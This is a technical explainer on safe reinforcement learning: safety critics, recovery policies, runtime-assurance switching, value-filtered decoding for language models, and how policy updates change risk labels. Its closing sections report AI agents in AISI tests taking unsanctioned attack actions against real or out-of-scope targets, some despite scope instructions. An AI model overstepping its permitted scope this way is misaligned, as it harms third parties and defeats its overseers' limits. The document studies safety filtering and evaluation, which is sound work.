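Srinivasan and colleagues call their method SQRL, short for "safety Q-functions for reinforcement learning". It deletes every action whose estimated risk is above a limit ε and rescales the probabilities of the rest:

π̄(a|s) ∝ π(a|s) if Q(s,a) ≤ ε, and 0 otherwise

Srinivasan and colleagues ask which policy they should train the safety critic for. They reject the mixture of all the agent's past policies as too pessimistic and choose the filtered policy π̄, which is the learned policy π with the actions the critic judges dangerous blocked. The critic's estimate Q should therefore be the risk of an action given that the same critic will keep blocking dangerous actions afterwards.

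This definition is circular, so the critic and the policy have to learn together. The agent collects runs with the current filter on, the critic learns from those runs, and the updated critic changes the filter. During practice, the agent picks actions with an estimated risk just below the limit, because they are the most informative about where the boundary lies.

The implementation differs from the definition. The recorded runs come from the filtered policy, but the training targets draw the next action, a′ in the safety-critic equation, from the unfiltered policy. Srinivasan and colleagues explain in an appendix that the critic rates most actions as likely to fail early in training, so a filter based on it would reject most safe actions. With a limit of 0.1 and perfect learning, this critic would score proceeding on the ledge at 0.122, the figure for policy A, rather than 0.104, the figure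 for the filtered agent, which always retreats.

The difference should shrink later in training, when the agent moves from an easier practice task to the target task, where it receives a penalty for proposing actions with a high estimated risk. The unfiltered policy then becomes more like the filtered one.

Srinivasan and colleagues prove that every policy the agent uses in this second stage has a discounted risk of at most ε. The proof assumes that the critic is exact, that the practice data cover everything the agent meets later, and that a safe action always exists. It also assumes that any action that can cause harm at the next step does so with a probability above ε. The result depends mostly on this last assumption. Leaving the discount aside, it means that an exact critic blocks every action that could cause immediate harm, so harm never happens. Retreating from the ledge violates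 the assumption for any ε above 0.02. The proof therefore doesn't cover environments with small, unavoidable risks, where the choice of continuation can determine whether an action is allowed.

### What SQRL achieved

The experiments used three simulated tasks. In one, an agent could cross a narrow bridge between two lava pits or take a longer route around them, while random noise disturbed its movements. In another, a four-legged robot that had practised walking at 0.3 metres per second learned to walk at 0.4. In the third, a five-fingered hand had to turn a cube further than it had when practising, without dropping it.

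While learning with SQRL, the agent fell in about 1% of attempts on the bridge task. The walking robot fell about 5% of the time, and roughly three times as often when it used the same learning algorithm without a critic. On the cube task, the SQRL agent dropped the cube less often than agents using any of the other methods, but the agent without a critic performed the task better. Srinivasan and colleagues say the filter can be too cautious on this task.

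The limit also changed the agent's behaviour as expected. With ε = 0.05, the agent took the long route around the lava, and with ε = 0.2 it went between the pits.

These filters react only to harm that is a few steps away. With the default discount of γ = 0.7 and limit of 0.1, harm that is certain to happen in seven steps scores 0.7⁷ ≈ 0.08, so the filter doesn't step in. An episode of the walking task lasts up to 500 steps. The filter can prevent a fall only if the robot can still save itself in the last six steps or so, which is plausible for a stumble but not for dangers that build up slowly.

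Re-estimating the critic for the filtered policy can also produce a cycle. Suppose the limit on the ledge is 0.11 and the first critic assumes policy A. Proceeding scores 0.122, so the filter blocks it, the agent always retreats, and the risk on L falls to 0.02. A new critic for this safer agent scores proceeding at only 0.104, so the filter allows it again. The agent returns to policy A, the next critic scores proceeding at 0.122, and the filter blocks it once more. This happens at any limit from 0.104 up to just below 0.122, because blocking the action brings its score down to the limit or below, and allowing it raises the score above the limit. If the agent proceeded one time in three, its risk on L would be 0.05 and proceeding would score exactly 0.11. But a filter that can only allow or block an action can't produce that mixture from policy A. A critic that changes gradually might settle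 near that score instead of alternating between 0.104 and 0.122.

### A separate recovery policy

SQRL's filter removes actions, and the learned policy chooses among the rest. *Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020) instead trains a second policy to take over. The task policy is trained only to maximize reward, and the recovery policy to minimize the critic's risk estimate. At each step, the task policy proposes an action. The agent takes that action if its estimated risk is at most ε, and otherwise the recovery policy chooses one.

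The critic estimates the risk of the two policies combined, which Thananjeyan and colleagues call the composite policy. The agent never runs the task policy alone, so a forecast for that policy would describe behaviour that doesn't occur. On the ledge, if the filter blocks proceeding and the agent freezes as its recovery, the critic would estimate a risk of 0.047 for an agent with policy A.

The cycle described above also occurs with the composite. With a limit of 0.11 and a risk on L of 0.047, proceeding scores 0.1094 and passes. Once the filter allows proceeding, its score goes back to 0.122, which is above the limit.

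Replacing actions complicates the task policy's training. Suppose the task policy proposes lunging and the recovery policy freezes instead. If the training data include only the freeze, the task policy learns nothing about what happens when it proposes a lunge. Thananjeyan and colleagues therefore relabel the task policy's data, pairing the proposed action with the outcome of the action the agent took, but keep the real action in the critic's data. Without this relabelling, the agent rarely completed its task in their tests.

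As a result, the task policy may never learn that lunging is dangerous. In its records, lunging has the same outcome as freezing, so training discourages proposing it only if freezing reduces the reward. An agent that always proposes lunging has a risk of 0.05 on the ledge while the filter works and 0.9 if somebody switches the filter off. The composite's risk is a forecast for the whole system and stops being valid if an engineer removes or replaces a part.

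### How well Recovery RL worked

Thananjeyan and colleagues tested the method on six simulated tasks, including mazes and lifting a block without toppling its neighbours. They also tested it on a surgical robot, the da Vinci Research Kit, which had to use camera images to move its instrument to within 2 millimetres of a target without touching obstacles. Before the agent learned a task, the researchers trained the critic and the recovery policy on recorded violations. For the navigation tasks, for example, they produced these violations by steering the agent into the nearest obstacle.

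Thananjeyan and colleagues scored Recovery RL and the methods they compared it with, including SQRL, by dividing the number of successes plus one by the number of violations plus one. Recovery RL scored 2 to 20 times as high as the next best method in simulation and 3 times as high on the surgical robot. The simulation results are averages over ten random seeds, but the robot results come from only three runs. In an earlier preprint, they reported factors of 2 to 80 in simulation and 12 on the robot, which was doing a different task.

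The score is very sensitive to violations when they are rare. A method with 500 successes and no violations scores 501, while one with 500 successes and four violations scores about 100, a fivefold difference. The separate counts of successes and violations still support the general result, because the other methods often completed the tasks about as many times as Recovery RL did, but with many more violations.

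The researchers also recorded how often the recovery policy was already active when a violation happened. They tried two versions of this policy. The model-free version learns directly which actions lower the critic's estimate, and the model-based version plans with a learned model of the world.

| Task | Violations during recovery, model-free | Violations during recovery, model-based |
|---|---|---|
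| Maze | 83% | 86% |
| Maze, from images | 72% | 58% |
| Lifting a block | 95% | 98% |
| Lifting a block near a moving arm | 55% | 27% |
| Surgical robot | 0% | Not tested |

In the ordinary maze and the simpler block task, the critic nearly always detected the danger before a violation, but the recovery policy couldn't prevent the violation. The recovery policy may have been too weak, or the critic may have detected the danger too late. Thananjeyan and colleagues count both as recovery failures. On the surgical robot, the critic missed the danger every time, so a better recovery policy wouldn't have helped.

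The discount and risk limit make late reactions likely. In the maze, the discount was 0.5 and the limit 0.15, so a collision that was certain to happen in three steps scored 0.125, which was below the limit. The recovery policy took over only when the collision was at most two steps away.

In both block tasks, the model-based recovery policy did much better than the model-free one. Thananjeyan and colleagues suggest this is because planning compensates for errors in the critic. A risk estimate made with one recovery policy may therefore not hold when the same task policy is paired with another.

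### Switching while the fallback can still help

Engineers who build aircraft and spacecraft have the same timing problem. In runtime assurance, a system runs an untrusted controller, such as an experimental neural network, and switches to a trusted safety controller when necessary. In *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning*, Miller, Zeitler and colleagues (2023) describe a popular switching rule that simulates the untrusted controller for a short time and lets it continue if the simulation shows no harm. They give counterexamples to this rule. Harm may already be unavoidable when the safety controller takes over, because of inertia and delays.

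The car from the first section shows why. It is travelling at 20 m/s, 30 metres from an obstacle. The untrusted controller keeps a constant speed, the safety controller brakes at 8 m/s², and once a second the system simulates the next second. At 30 metres, the simulation ends with the car still 10 metres from the obstacle, so the untrusted controller continues. A second later, the simulation predicts a crash and the safety controller takes over. The car needs 25 metres to stop but has only 10, so it hits the obstacle at about 15 m/s.

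Looking two seconds ahead would save this car but not one that starts 42 metres away. The simulation for that car ends 2 metres short of the obstacle, so the untrusted controller continues for another second. The safety controller takes over at 22 metres, which is 3 metres too late.

The remedy is a stricter test than whether harm will occur. Miller and colleagues define the recoverable set as a set of safe states from which the safety controller is guaranteed to keep the system safe. The untrusted controller may act only if the system will still be in this set at the next check. At 30 metres, another second at constant speed would leave the car 10 metres from the obstacle, outside the recoverable set, so the safety controller brakes at once and the car stops with 5 metres to spare. One second of lookahead is now enough because the recoverable set already accounts for what the safety controller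 will do afterwards.

The recoverable set resembles the viability kernel, but it depends on one particular controller. For a car at 20 m/s, the recoverable set begins at 50 metres if the safety controller brakes at only 4 m/s², while the kernel begins at 25 metres. An engineer who used the kernel to decide when to switch to this controller would switch too late.

Miller and colleagues show that using the recoverable set can also be too cautious, sometimes ruling out safe uses of the untrusted controller. If the untrusted controller would steer around the obstacle but the safety controller can only brake, the system would brake even though the car was going to miss the obstacle, because the check accounts only for what the safety controller could do.

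Shields are a related kind of filter. As Miller and colleagues describe them, shields permit an action only if some policy could keep the system safe from the next state onward. This avoids committing to one fallback, but finding the safe actions requires solving a game on a model of the system, which can take a lot of computation. The agent also needs the shield throughout deployment.

An agent can learn such a filter instead. Eisele and colleagues train one on simulated runs. Miller and colleagues learn the switching rule. They treat the choice of controller as the action in a new decision problem that rewards using the untrusted controller, then modify the rewards to penalise unsafe runs. They prove that if the best policy for the modified rewards has a total reward of at least zero, it is the best safe policy for the original problem.

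A learned rule of this kind accounts for both controllers, so it can leave the untrusted controller in charge while that controller steers around an obstacle. In simulations of vehicles following a leader and avoiding obstacles, the rule used the untrusted controller significantly more than existing methods did in most scenarios. However, the guarantee applies to an optimal policy, and reinforcement learning may only approximate one.

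### Filtering a language model's words

The same ideas apply to language models, which write text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The state is the prompt plus the response so far, and the action is the next token. *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues, 2026) defines the value V of a partial response as the probability that the finished response will be safe if the original model, called the base model, writes the rest. The base model's current-policy risk is therefore 1 − V. Adding a token determines the next state exactly, so a token's action risk is the state risk of the text with that token added.

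Their filter deletes every token whose value is below a threshold c and rescales the probabilities of the others. This is the same operation as in SQRL, with a risk limit of 1 − c. But the values are always computed as if the unfiltered base model will write the rest of the response, even though the filter stays on.

Einbinder and colleagues prove that this mismatch is harmless when the values are exact, in that filtering never lowers the probability of a safe response. The proof works backwards from the end, where a response is either safe or unsafe regardless of which policy wrote it. One token earlier, the current value is the average of the next values under the base model, by the martingale property. If the current value is at least c, the deleted tokens all have below-average values, so deleting them cannot lower the average. If the current value is below c, every remaining token has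 a value of at least c, so their average is higher than the current value. Repeating this step for each earlier token extends the result back to the prompt. The filtered model's chance of a safe response is also at least c, as long as some first token passes the filter.

The same argument applies to the ledge. With a limit of 0.11 and policy A as the continuation, the filter blocks proceeding, and the agent's risk falls from 0.112 to 0.02. There is no cycle, because the scores always refer to policy A, even when the filter changes. The filter is unnecessarily cautious, though, because proceeding keeps its score of 0.122 and stays blocked, although its risk would be 0.104 for the filtered agent. The argument also supports SQRL's shortcut of drawing the next action from the unfiltered policy, since an accurate critic of this kind can overestimate the filtered agent's risk but can't underestimate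 it.

### Limiting needless interventions

A filter can also disturb responses that would have been safe without it. Let p be the probability that the base model answers a prompt safely. Einbinder and colleagues prove that, among responses that would have ended safely,

P(V ever falls below c) ≤ c/(1 − c) × E[(1 − p)/p]

where the average is over the prompts that led to those responses. To see where this comes from, take a prompt with p = 0.95. The odds of an unsafe ending, (1 − V)/V, start at 1 to 19. Among responses that end safely, the average of these odds stays constant as the model writes. A quantity that is never negative and has a constant average can reach 19 times its starting value with a probability of at most 1/19. So V falls below 0.5 in at most 5.3% of safe responses to this prompt. With c = 0.8, the bound is 21%.

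For a prompt with p no higher than c, the bound is at least 1, so it does not rule out the filter disturbing every safe response. This matters most for prompts that ask for something harmful, because the base model may be unlikely to answer them safely.

In practice, nobody knows the exact values. Einbinder and colleagues estimate them with a small neural network that takes the language model's internal activations as input. Errors in these estimates can break the bound, so they set the threshold with separate data. They collect responses from the base model, keep the safe ones and record the lowest estimated value that each reaches. They then choose c so that at most a share α of safe responses should fall below it. This limit holds however poor the estimates are, provided new prompts resemble those in the data. But the proof that filtering never lowers safety still requires exact values.

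### What the filter did in tests

The table shows that without the filter, 84% of responses to HH-RLHF prompts and 86% of responses to BeaverTails prompts were harmless.

| α | HH-RLHF harmless | HH-RLHF helpful | BeaverTails harmless | BeaverTails helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 83.0% | 50.0% | 86.5% | 57.0% |
| 0.25 | 89.5% | 47.5% | 85.5% | 55.5% |
| 0.45 | 93.5% | 45.0% | 90.0% | 56.0% |
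| 0.65 | 96.0% | 43.0% | 92.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.85 | 96.0% | 42.0% | 95.0% | 47.0% |

With α = 0.05, the filter made no measurable difference to safety. The standard errors are about two percentage points for harmlessness and 3.5 for helpfulness. With α = 0.45, the filter cut the share of harmful responses on HH-RLHF from 16% to 6.5%, but this setting allows it to disturb up to 45% of safe responses. The measured rate of needless interventions stayed close to α.

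Helpfulness fell as α rose, but the drop is hard to interpret because the rating instructions count any refusal as unhelpful, including a refusal to help with a crime. Part of the drop may therefore come from the filter preventing harmful answers, as intended.

Llama 3.1 8B, an open language model, gave the safety ratings and also labelled the filter's training data. The researchers agreed with it on 256 of 280 examples, or 91%. The filter may have learned some of the model's mistakes, which would count as successes when the same model rates the results.

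The filter also made some responses worse. In one published example, the base model declines to explain how to make a Molotov cocktail, but the filtered response goes on to describe one. This could happen occasionally even with exact values, because the proof concerns the probability of a safe response, not each individual response.

Einbinder and colleagues compared their filter with three methods that use the same value estimates in other ways, for example by making every token more or less likely according to its value. Their filter kept responses much closer to the base model's than the other methods did. It balanced safety and helpfulness about as well or better on the two sets of prompts in the table, but had no advantage on a third, PKU-SafeRLHF.

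They also added random noise to the value estimates and compared the filter with one of these methods, controlled decoding. The filter gave safer responses in 14 of 15 settings. But controlled decoding ran at the weakest setting from the main experiments. The researchers chose that setting to match the two methods' thresholds, and it changes the relative odds of two tokens by at most 22%. Because controlled decoding was barely intervening, the comparison is only weak evidence that the filter works better under noise.

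Like SQRL, the filter needs a rule for when nothing passes. It draws up to 40 candidate tokens and, if all of them fail, takes the one with the highest estimated value. If the values were exact, at least one token would pass at every step after the first, because values that average at least c must include one that is at least c. Later failures must come from errors in the estimates or from passing tokens that the 40 draws missed. The rule was used in fewer than 10% of cases at most settings, but in 68% on HH-RLHF with α = 0.85.

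## How risk labels change when the policy is updated

Retraining an agent can make a state's risk label wrong even if the environment hasn't changed, because the label was based on the old policy.

Suppose the agent in the ledge example is updated twice. The first update replaces policy A with policy B, which retreats half the time and proceeds half the time. Under B, the risk at L satisfies r = 0.01 + 0.05 + 0.1r, so r ≈ 0.067. The second update replaces B with policy C, which proceeds with probability 0.8 and lunges with probability 0.2. Under C, r = 0.08 + 0.18 + 0.16r, so r ≈ 0.310.

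| Policy | Retreat | Proceed | Lunge | Risk on L | Label at a limit of 0.1 | Minimum and maximum risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.112 | Dangerous | 0.02 and 0.9 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.067 | Not dangerous | 0.02 and 0.9 |
| C | 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.310 | Dangerous | 0.02 and 0.9 |

The label flips twice, while the minimum and maximum risk stay the same. If the agent still approaches the ledge half the time, the label for open ground also flips.

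Labels on actions can be more stable. Only the risk of proceeding changes. It falls from 0.122 to 0.113 and then rises to 0.162, but it always stays above the limit.

Many learning systems keep old runs and train on all of them together. With equal numbers of stored outcomes from B and C, the average risk on the ledge is 0.188, nearly three times B's risk and well below C's. This is the risk of an agent that tosses a coin at the start of each run and then follows B or C to the end. The SQRL paper rejects data from all past policies as too pessimistic, which is right for an agent that keeps getting safer. But C is riskier than B, so after the update to C the mixture is too optimistic.

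Pooled figures for AI models have the same problem. The UK's AI Security Institute ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times across several models. In 10 runs, or 8%, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations on the live internet. But 17 of the 19 recorded actions came from a single model, Anthropic's Mythos 5. The other two involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with its misuse safeguards switched off. The 8% depends on how many runs each model had, so it isn't a forecast for any single model.

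### How much one update can change the risk

If an update is small, an engineer can put an upper bound on the change in risk without running the new policy. Let ε be the largest total variation distance between the old and new policies in any state. This distance is the share of probability that must move between actions to turn one policy into the other. On the ledge, it is 0.4 between A and B and 0.5 between B and C.

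We can compare the old and new policies by imagining two copies of the agent that start in the same state, one following each policy. We can link their random choices so that they pick the same action as often as possible, a technique called coupling. While the copies are in the same state, the chance that they pick different actions at each step is at most ε. When their actions match, we can give them the same outcome too, so they stay together. The chance that they separate within H steps is therefore at most Hε. If they don't separate, either both come to harm or neither does, so their risks over H steps differ by at most Hε.

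With H = 100 and ε = 0.001, the bound is 0.1, which equals the limit. An update that changes one action in a thousand could therefore turn a state with a risk of 0.01 into a dangerous one.

This bound is nearly exact for an agent that always has a fatal action available. If an update makes the agent take that action one time in a thousand, its risk over 100 steps rises from 0 to 0.095. On the ledge, an update that moves 0.001 of policy A's probability from proceeding to lunging raises the risk by only about 0.001, because an agent that reaches the ledge makes about 1.2 decisions there.

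An exact formula takes this into account. For a run that starts on the ledge, the change in risk equals the average number of decisions made there under the new policy, multiplied by the change in average action risk, assuming the agent follows the old policy after each action. Under policy B, the average action risk is 0.067. If the agent picks its next action by policy C and then goes back to B, the average is 0.271, which is 0.204 higher. C makes 1.19 decisions on the ledge on average, so the full increase in risk is 1.19 × 0.204, or 0.243. To use the formula, however, the engineer must know the action risk of lunging, and B never lunges.

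The coupling bound also requires the limit to hold in every state. An update that is small on average over the recorded states can still change the policy completely in a rare one. Small updates also add up, so 400 updates of 0.001 each are enough to turn A into B.

Another kind of limit, used by the earlier method SPoRt and discussed in *SafeAdapt* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026), allows no action to become more than α times as likely as before. Any run of H steps can then become at most α^H times as likely, so the risk of harm within H steps can grow by at most the same factor. With α = 1.01, the factor is 2.7 over 100 steps and 145 over 500. *SafeAdapt* points out that the guarantee becomes useless over long episodes.

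A ratio limit is most useful when harm is already rare. With α = 1.01, a risk of 0.001 over 100 steps stays below 0.003. The limit would also block the update from B to C, because an action with probability 0 must keep probability 0. But for the same reason, it would stop the agent from learning a new way to recover.

### Safe regions that grow during training

In systems with predictable outcomes, a policy either avoids harm forever from a given state or it doesn't. The policy's feasible region is the set of states from which it avoids harm forever. *The Feasibility Theory of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) analyses how this region relates to the viability kernel, which the paper calls the maximum feasible region.

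A policy's safe region always lies inside the kernel, because if that policy keeps the agent safe starting from a state, then some policy does. If training teaches the car at 20 m/s to brake at 8 m/s² instead of 4, its safe region begins 25 metres from the obstacle instead of 50, and every state between those distances changes from unsafe to safe. Training cannot change the labels of states closer than 25 metres.

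The paper illustrates this with an emergency-braking task, in which the policy had to keep the car out of states from which a violation is unavoidable. After 50 training steps, the policy met this condition at the first moment of the run but not at the second. The car hadn't yet violated the real constraint, but it could no longer avoid doing so, and later it did. After 10,000 training steps, the car stayed within the permitted states for the whole run.

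According to Yang and colleagues, a policy typically starts with random parameters and a small feasible region, which grows as training reduces violations. But the region doesn't always grow, because an update that earns more reward can also make an agent less safe, as with policy C in the ledge example.

### Feasible policy iteration

*Feasible Policy Iteration for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2023), an earlier paper by the same group, gives a training method that, under certain conditions, keeps every safe state safe when the policy is updated. Each iteration calculates how much reward the current policy earns from each state, identifies the policy's feasible region, and then updates the policy by different rules inside and outside that region.

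The region can be identified by giving each state a score that is 0 if following the current policy from that state never leads to harm. The discounted risk is one such score.

Outside the region, the new policy picks the action that leads to the lowest score. Inside the region, it picks the action with the most reward among those that keep the agent there.

The car example shows how a state can join the region. At 20 m/s and 40 metres from the obstacle, the car crashes under a policy that brakes at 4 m/s². If it first brakes at 8 m/s² for one second, it covers 16 metres and slows to 12 m/s. The old policy can then stop it in 18 of the remaining 24 metres, so the new state has a score of 0. An update that minimises the score will therefore choose this first action or another with an equally low score.

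The proof that the region never shrinks compares the new policy with the old one, one step at a time:

1. Let the new policy choose one action and the old policy choose the rest. The score cannot rise. Outside the region, the new action leads to the lowest available score, and inside it, the new action leads to another state with a score of 0.
2. Let the new policy choose a second action before the old one takes over. The same argument applies at the state the agent has reached, so the score still cannot rise.
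3. Continue for every later action. The new policy's score is at most the old policy's score in every state, so a state that had a score of 0 keeps it.

Yang and colleagues also prove that each round reduces the gap between the current scores and the lowest possible ones to at most γ times its previous size. The proofs require a finite number of states and actions, predictable outcomes and exact scores. They also require that updates inside the region keep the agent there.

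The guarantee doesn't carry over to a region defined by a small permitted risk. Suppose the limit on the ledge is 0.12 and the agent follows policy B, so the ledge counts as safe. Proceeding once and then returning to B has a risk of 0.113, which is within the limit. If proceeding earns the most reward, the updated policy proceeds every time. Its risk is 0.125, so the ledge is no longer in the region. This happens because the agent uses the permitted risk to earn reward, and does so again at the next step. An update that only reduced risk would not have this problem.

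With neural networks, the scores are only approximate. The practical version of the method counts a state as safe if its score is below 0.1. This is reasonable if an agent that can avoid harm for some fixed number of steps can also avoid it forever.

This version had no violations in tests with three random seeds on four control tasks: following another car, staying in a lane, balancing a pendulum and flying a quadrotor. Yang and colleagues also tested constrained policy optimisation, an older method that limits the size of each update and requires the new policy to meet the safety constraint. This method violated the constraint in every lane-keeping episode and in about 4% of car-following episodes, but never in the other two tasks.

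They attribute such failures to early training, when there may be no small update that makes a random policy safe. The older method then usually stops optimizing reward until it has reduced the violations. Their own method had few violations, though not always zero, on four harder robot tasks. Pictures taken during training on the control tasks show the safe regions growing, but some states could have temporarily left those regions between pictures.

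### Running the new policy

The most direct way to fix an outdated label is to discard the old outcomes and run the new policy. The number of runs needed depends on how close the new risk is to the limit. For a standard error of half the gap between them, B needs about 220 runs and C about 20, compared with 2,800 for A. Nobody knows in advance how many runs will be needed, and the next update makes the new outcomes outdated too.

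Old data can still reduce the testing needed by showing where to test. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, tried this on a simulated racing car that could crash into walls and a simulated humanoid that could fall over. After training, the typical humanoid fell only once in 110,000 episodes. It had trained for 300,000 episodes, so finding enough failures to learn from would have taken more episodes than training the agent.

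Earlier versions of the same agents failed much more often than the finished ones. Uesato and colleagues trained a network on those failures to predict the probability of failure from a given starting condition, such as the shape of the track or the humanoid's initial posture. They then sampled many starting conditions, ran the finished agent from the one with the highest predicted probability, and repeated this until the agent failed.

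| | Racing car | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes to find a failure, random testing | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| Episodes to find a failure, with the predictor | 5 | 33 |
| Typical reduction | 198 times | 3,100 times |
| Episodes to estimate the risk, random testing | 11,000 | 510,000 |
| Episodes to estimate the risk, with the predictor | 750 | 15,000 |

The search results are medians over five agents. The risk estimates are within a factor of three of the true risk with 95% confidence. The search reduced time by less than it reduced episodes, because training the predictor also takes time. With training time included, the search was 27 times faster for the car and 61 times faster for the humanoid.

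Estimating the risk takes more episodes than finding one failure because the tests must cover every way the agent fails. The estimate must also correct for testing hard starts more often than they occur in normal use. Suppose 1% of starts are hard, and the agent fails in a tenth of those and never elsewhere. Its overall risk is 0.001. If half the tests use hard starts, 100 tests produce about five failures instead of 0.1. Hard starts are then 50 times as common as in normal use, so each failure counts as one-fiftieth of a failure. The estimated risk is 0.05/50, or 0.001, which matches the overall risk.

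The final estimate comes from runs of the new agent, so errors in the predictor don't bias it as long as every start where the agent can fail has some chance of being selected. But those errors can make the estimate very unreliable. If the predictor rates the hard starts as almost perfectly safe, nearly all the tests will use easy starts, and the estimate will usually be 0.

#### When old failures transfer

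Uesato and colleagues use a simple model to explain when failures of earlier agents are informative about the current one. Suppose the probability of failure is g(x)h(θ), where g depends on the starting condition x and h depends on the agent θ. Weak agents then fail from the same starting conditions as strong ones, only more often. The predictor can learn g from the weak agents, and even a large error in h doesn't change which starting conditions look most dangerous.

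The update from A to B roughly fits this model, because proceeding causes most of the harm under both policies. The update to C does not, because lunging causes about 70% of C's harm and neither earlier policy ever lunges. A tester guided by the old failures would still go to the ledge, though for the wrong reason. But if there were a second ledge where A and B always retreated safely and C lunged, the old labels would rank it among the safest places to start.

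Repeating past failures exactly is a less reliable way to test an agent than learning a pattern from them. Uesato and colleagues also tried restarting agents from every condition that had caused a failure in training. This often found failures much faster than random testing, but one humanoid agent survived all of these starts and still failed from others. An agent can learn to handle the cases it practised on and still have the underlying weakness.

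The predictor also helped to choose between versions of an agent. Random testing found no failures in 36 of the 50 humanoid agents saved during training, so it could not rank those 36. Tests guided by the predictor identified a version more than three times as reliable as the one selected by random testing.

### Recomputing labels from old data

An engineer can keep the old recorded steps and recompute their targets with the safety-critic equation, drawing the next action a′ from the new policy. Feasible policy iteration uses stored steps this way when it trains a neural network.

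After the policy is updated from B to C, the critic starts with B's estimate of 0.067 for the ledge. The first round of recomputation raises it to 0.271, the second to 0.303, and later rounds bring it close to 0.310. The estimate for open ground stays at 0.067 in the first round, because that round uses the old value for the ledge, and rises to 0.169 in the second. The label for open ground is therefore wrong for one round longer, and the labels for states further from the danger take even longer to correct.

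Recomputing the risk needs no new runs if the records include every action that the new policy takes. B's records contain no lunges, so the critic has to estimate their risk without data. If it estimates 0.1, the recomputed risk on the ledge is 0.119. Twenty runs of policy C would probably include several lunges and reveal the error. Recomputation therefore needs the fewest new runs when an update changes how often the agent takes actions already in the records, and it is least reliable when the update introduces new actions.

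### Giving the critic the policy as an input

A critic can also learn how risk varies with the policy, so that an engineer can ask for the label of a new policy before running it. On the ledge, the exact answer is

r = (0.02R + 0.05F + 0.1P + 0.9U) / (1 − 0.2P)

where R, F, P and U are the probabilities of retreating, freezing, proceeding and lunging. A network that receives these four numbers could learn the formula from outcomes under many different policies. It would then give 0.067 for B and 0.310 for C without any further training.

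The example policies must differ in each feature whose effect on risk the network needs to learn. With outcomes from A and B alone, the network could learn how risk changes as the agent retreats more often, but it could learn nothing about the 0.9.

A neural-network policy may have millions of parameters, so the critic needs a shorter description of it. In a simple example from Uesato and colleagues' study, the predictor receives the training iteration number and the amount of random exploration, along with the starting condition. These inputs can represent gradual improvement during one training process, but they can't distinguish between two updates made at the same iteration, even if one leads to B and the other to C.

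An alternative is to describe a policy by its actions in a fixed set of test states. This would distinguish B from C if the ledge were one of the test states. If an update changed the policy's actions only in states outside the set, the description would stay the same, and so would the label.

### Labels that hold for every policy

The last remedy is to use labels that don't refer to a policy. SafeAdapt, a method proposed by Anisimov and colleagues, labels an action unsafe if it has any chance of causing harm at the next step. Later decisions don't affect this label. An engineer can often write a rule for assigning it, such as "moving towards an adjacent hole is unsafe".

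The method takes a policy that is safe on an old task and retrains it for a new one, while trying to keep it safe on the old task throughout. It lists every state that has at least one unsafe action, then calculates how far each of the network's parameters can move before the agent might choose an unsafe action in one of those states. If a training update moves a parameter past its limit, the method returns it to the nearest permitted value.

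To certify a whole range of parameters, the method adds up the probabilities that the policy assigns to safe actions. In a state with n safe actions, a total above n/(n + 1) guarantees that the most likely action is safe. If the most likely action were unsafe, with probability q, each safe action would have probability at most q, so the safe total would be at most nq. It would also be at most 1 − q, and together these bounds limit it to n/(n + 1). The method calculates a lower bound on the safe total over the whole permitted range and keeps that bound above n/(n + 1).

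Anisimov and colleagues tested SafeAdapt on two small grid worlds. In Frozen Lake, the agent must avoid holes, and in Poisoned Apple, it must collect good apples and leave the poisoned ones. The positions of the holes and apples change between the old and new tasks. The table compares SafeAdapt with unrestricted retraining and with elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which penalises changes to parameters that were important for the old task. The results are averages over ten random seeds.

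| Task and method | Critical states with a safe choice, old task | Safe episodes, old task | Reward, old task | Reward, new task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen Lake, unrestricted | 88% | 10% | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Frozen Lake, EWC | 94% | 60% | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| Frozen Lake, SafeAdapt | 100% | 100% | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Poisoned Apple, unrestricted | 93% | 100% | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| Poisoned Apple, EWC | 93% | 100% | 1.02 | 0.86 |
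| Poisoned Apple, SafeAdapt | 100% | 100% | 0.91 | 0.96 |

In Frozen Lake, unrestricted retraining made the agent unsafe in only 12% of the critical states, but 90% of its episodes on the old task ended in harm. In Poisoned Apple, the agent also had unsafe preferences in some states, but it never reached those states during the test episodes, so counting harms would not have revealed the change. On the largest Frozen Lake grid (8×8), SafeAdapt stayed safe on the old task but did slightly worse on the new one.

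The guarantee covers only the old task and only an agent that always takes its most likely action. With three safe actions out of four, the threshold is 0.75, so an agent that picks actions at random according to its policy could still choose the unsafe one almost a quarter of the time. The method also must list every critical state, which is practical for a small grid but not for a robot with continuous movements.

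Looking only one step ahead makes the labels independent of the policy but limits their use. On the ledge, every action can cause immediate harm, so the method can't certify any of them as safe. On open ground, approaching the ledge counts as safe. The method rules out dead-ends by assuming that every critical state has a safe action. For the car, an engineer would first have to expand the harm set to include every state from which the car can't stop, which means computing the viability kernel.

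Minimum-risk labels account for harm further in the future and stay the same through both updates. An engineer can also take the four actions' risks under the best recovery and average them using each policy's action probabilities. This gives 0.096 for A, 0.062 for B and 0.263 for C, without any new runs. The figures rank the policies correctly, but they are all too low because they assume perfect behaviour after the first action, and for policy A the error is large enough to change the label.

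### The same test with different AI models

Developers of AI agents often replace one model with another, which can change behaviour far more than a single training update. In September 2026, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attack activity in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), Astra completed an unrequested attack on software outside the scope of the test in 29.2% of its runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of its own, and GPT-5.5 never did.

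AISI tested Astra before its public release, with OpenAI's classifiers for blocking such activity switched off. The tests took place entirely in simulation, and Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* adds that the environment had no internet access. When AISI rewrote the instructions to limit the scope to the listed local systems, Astra still occasionally completed an attack on simulated targets outside that scope.

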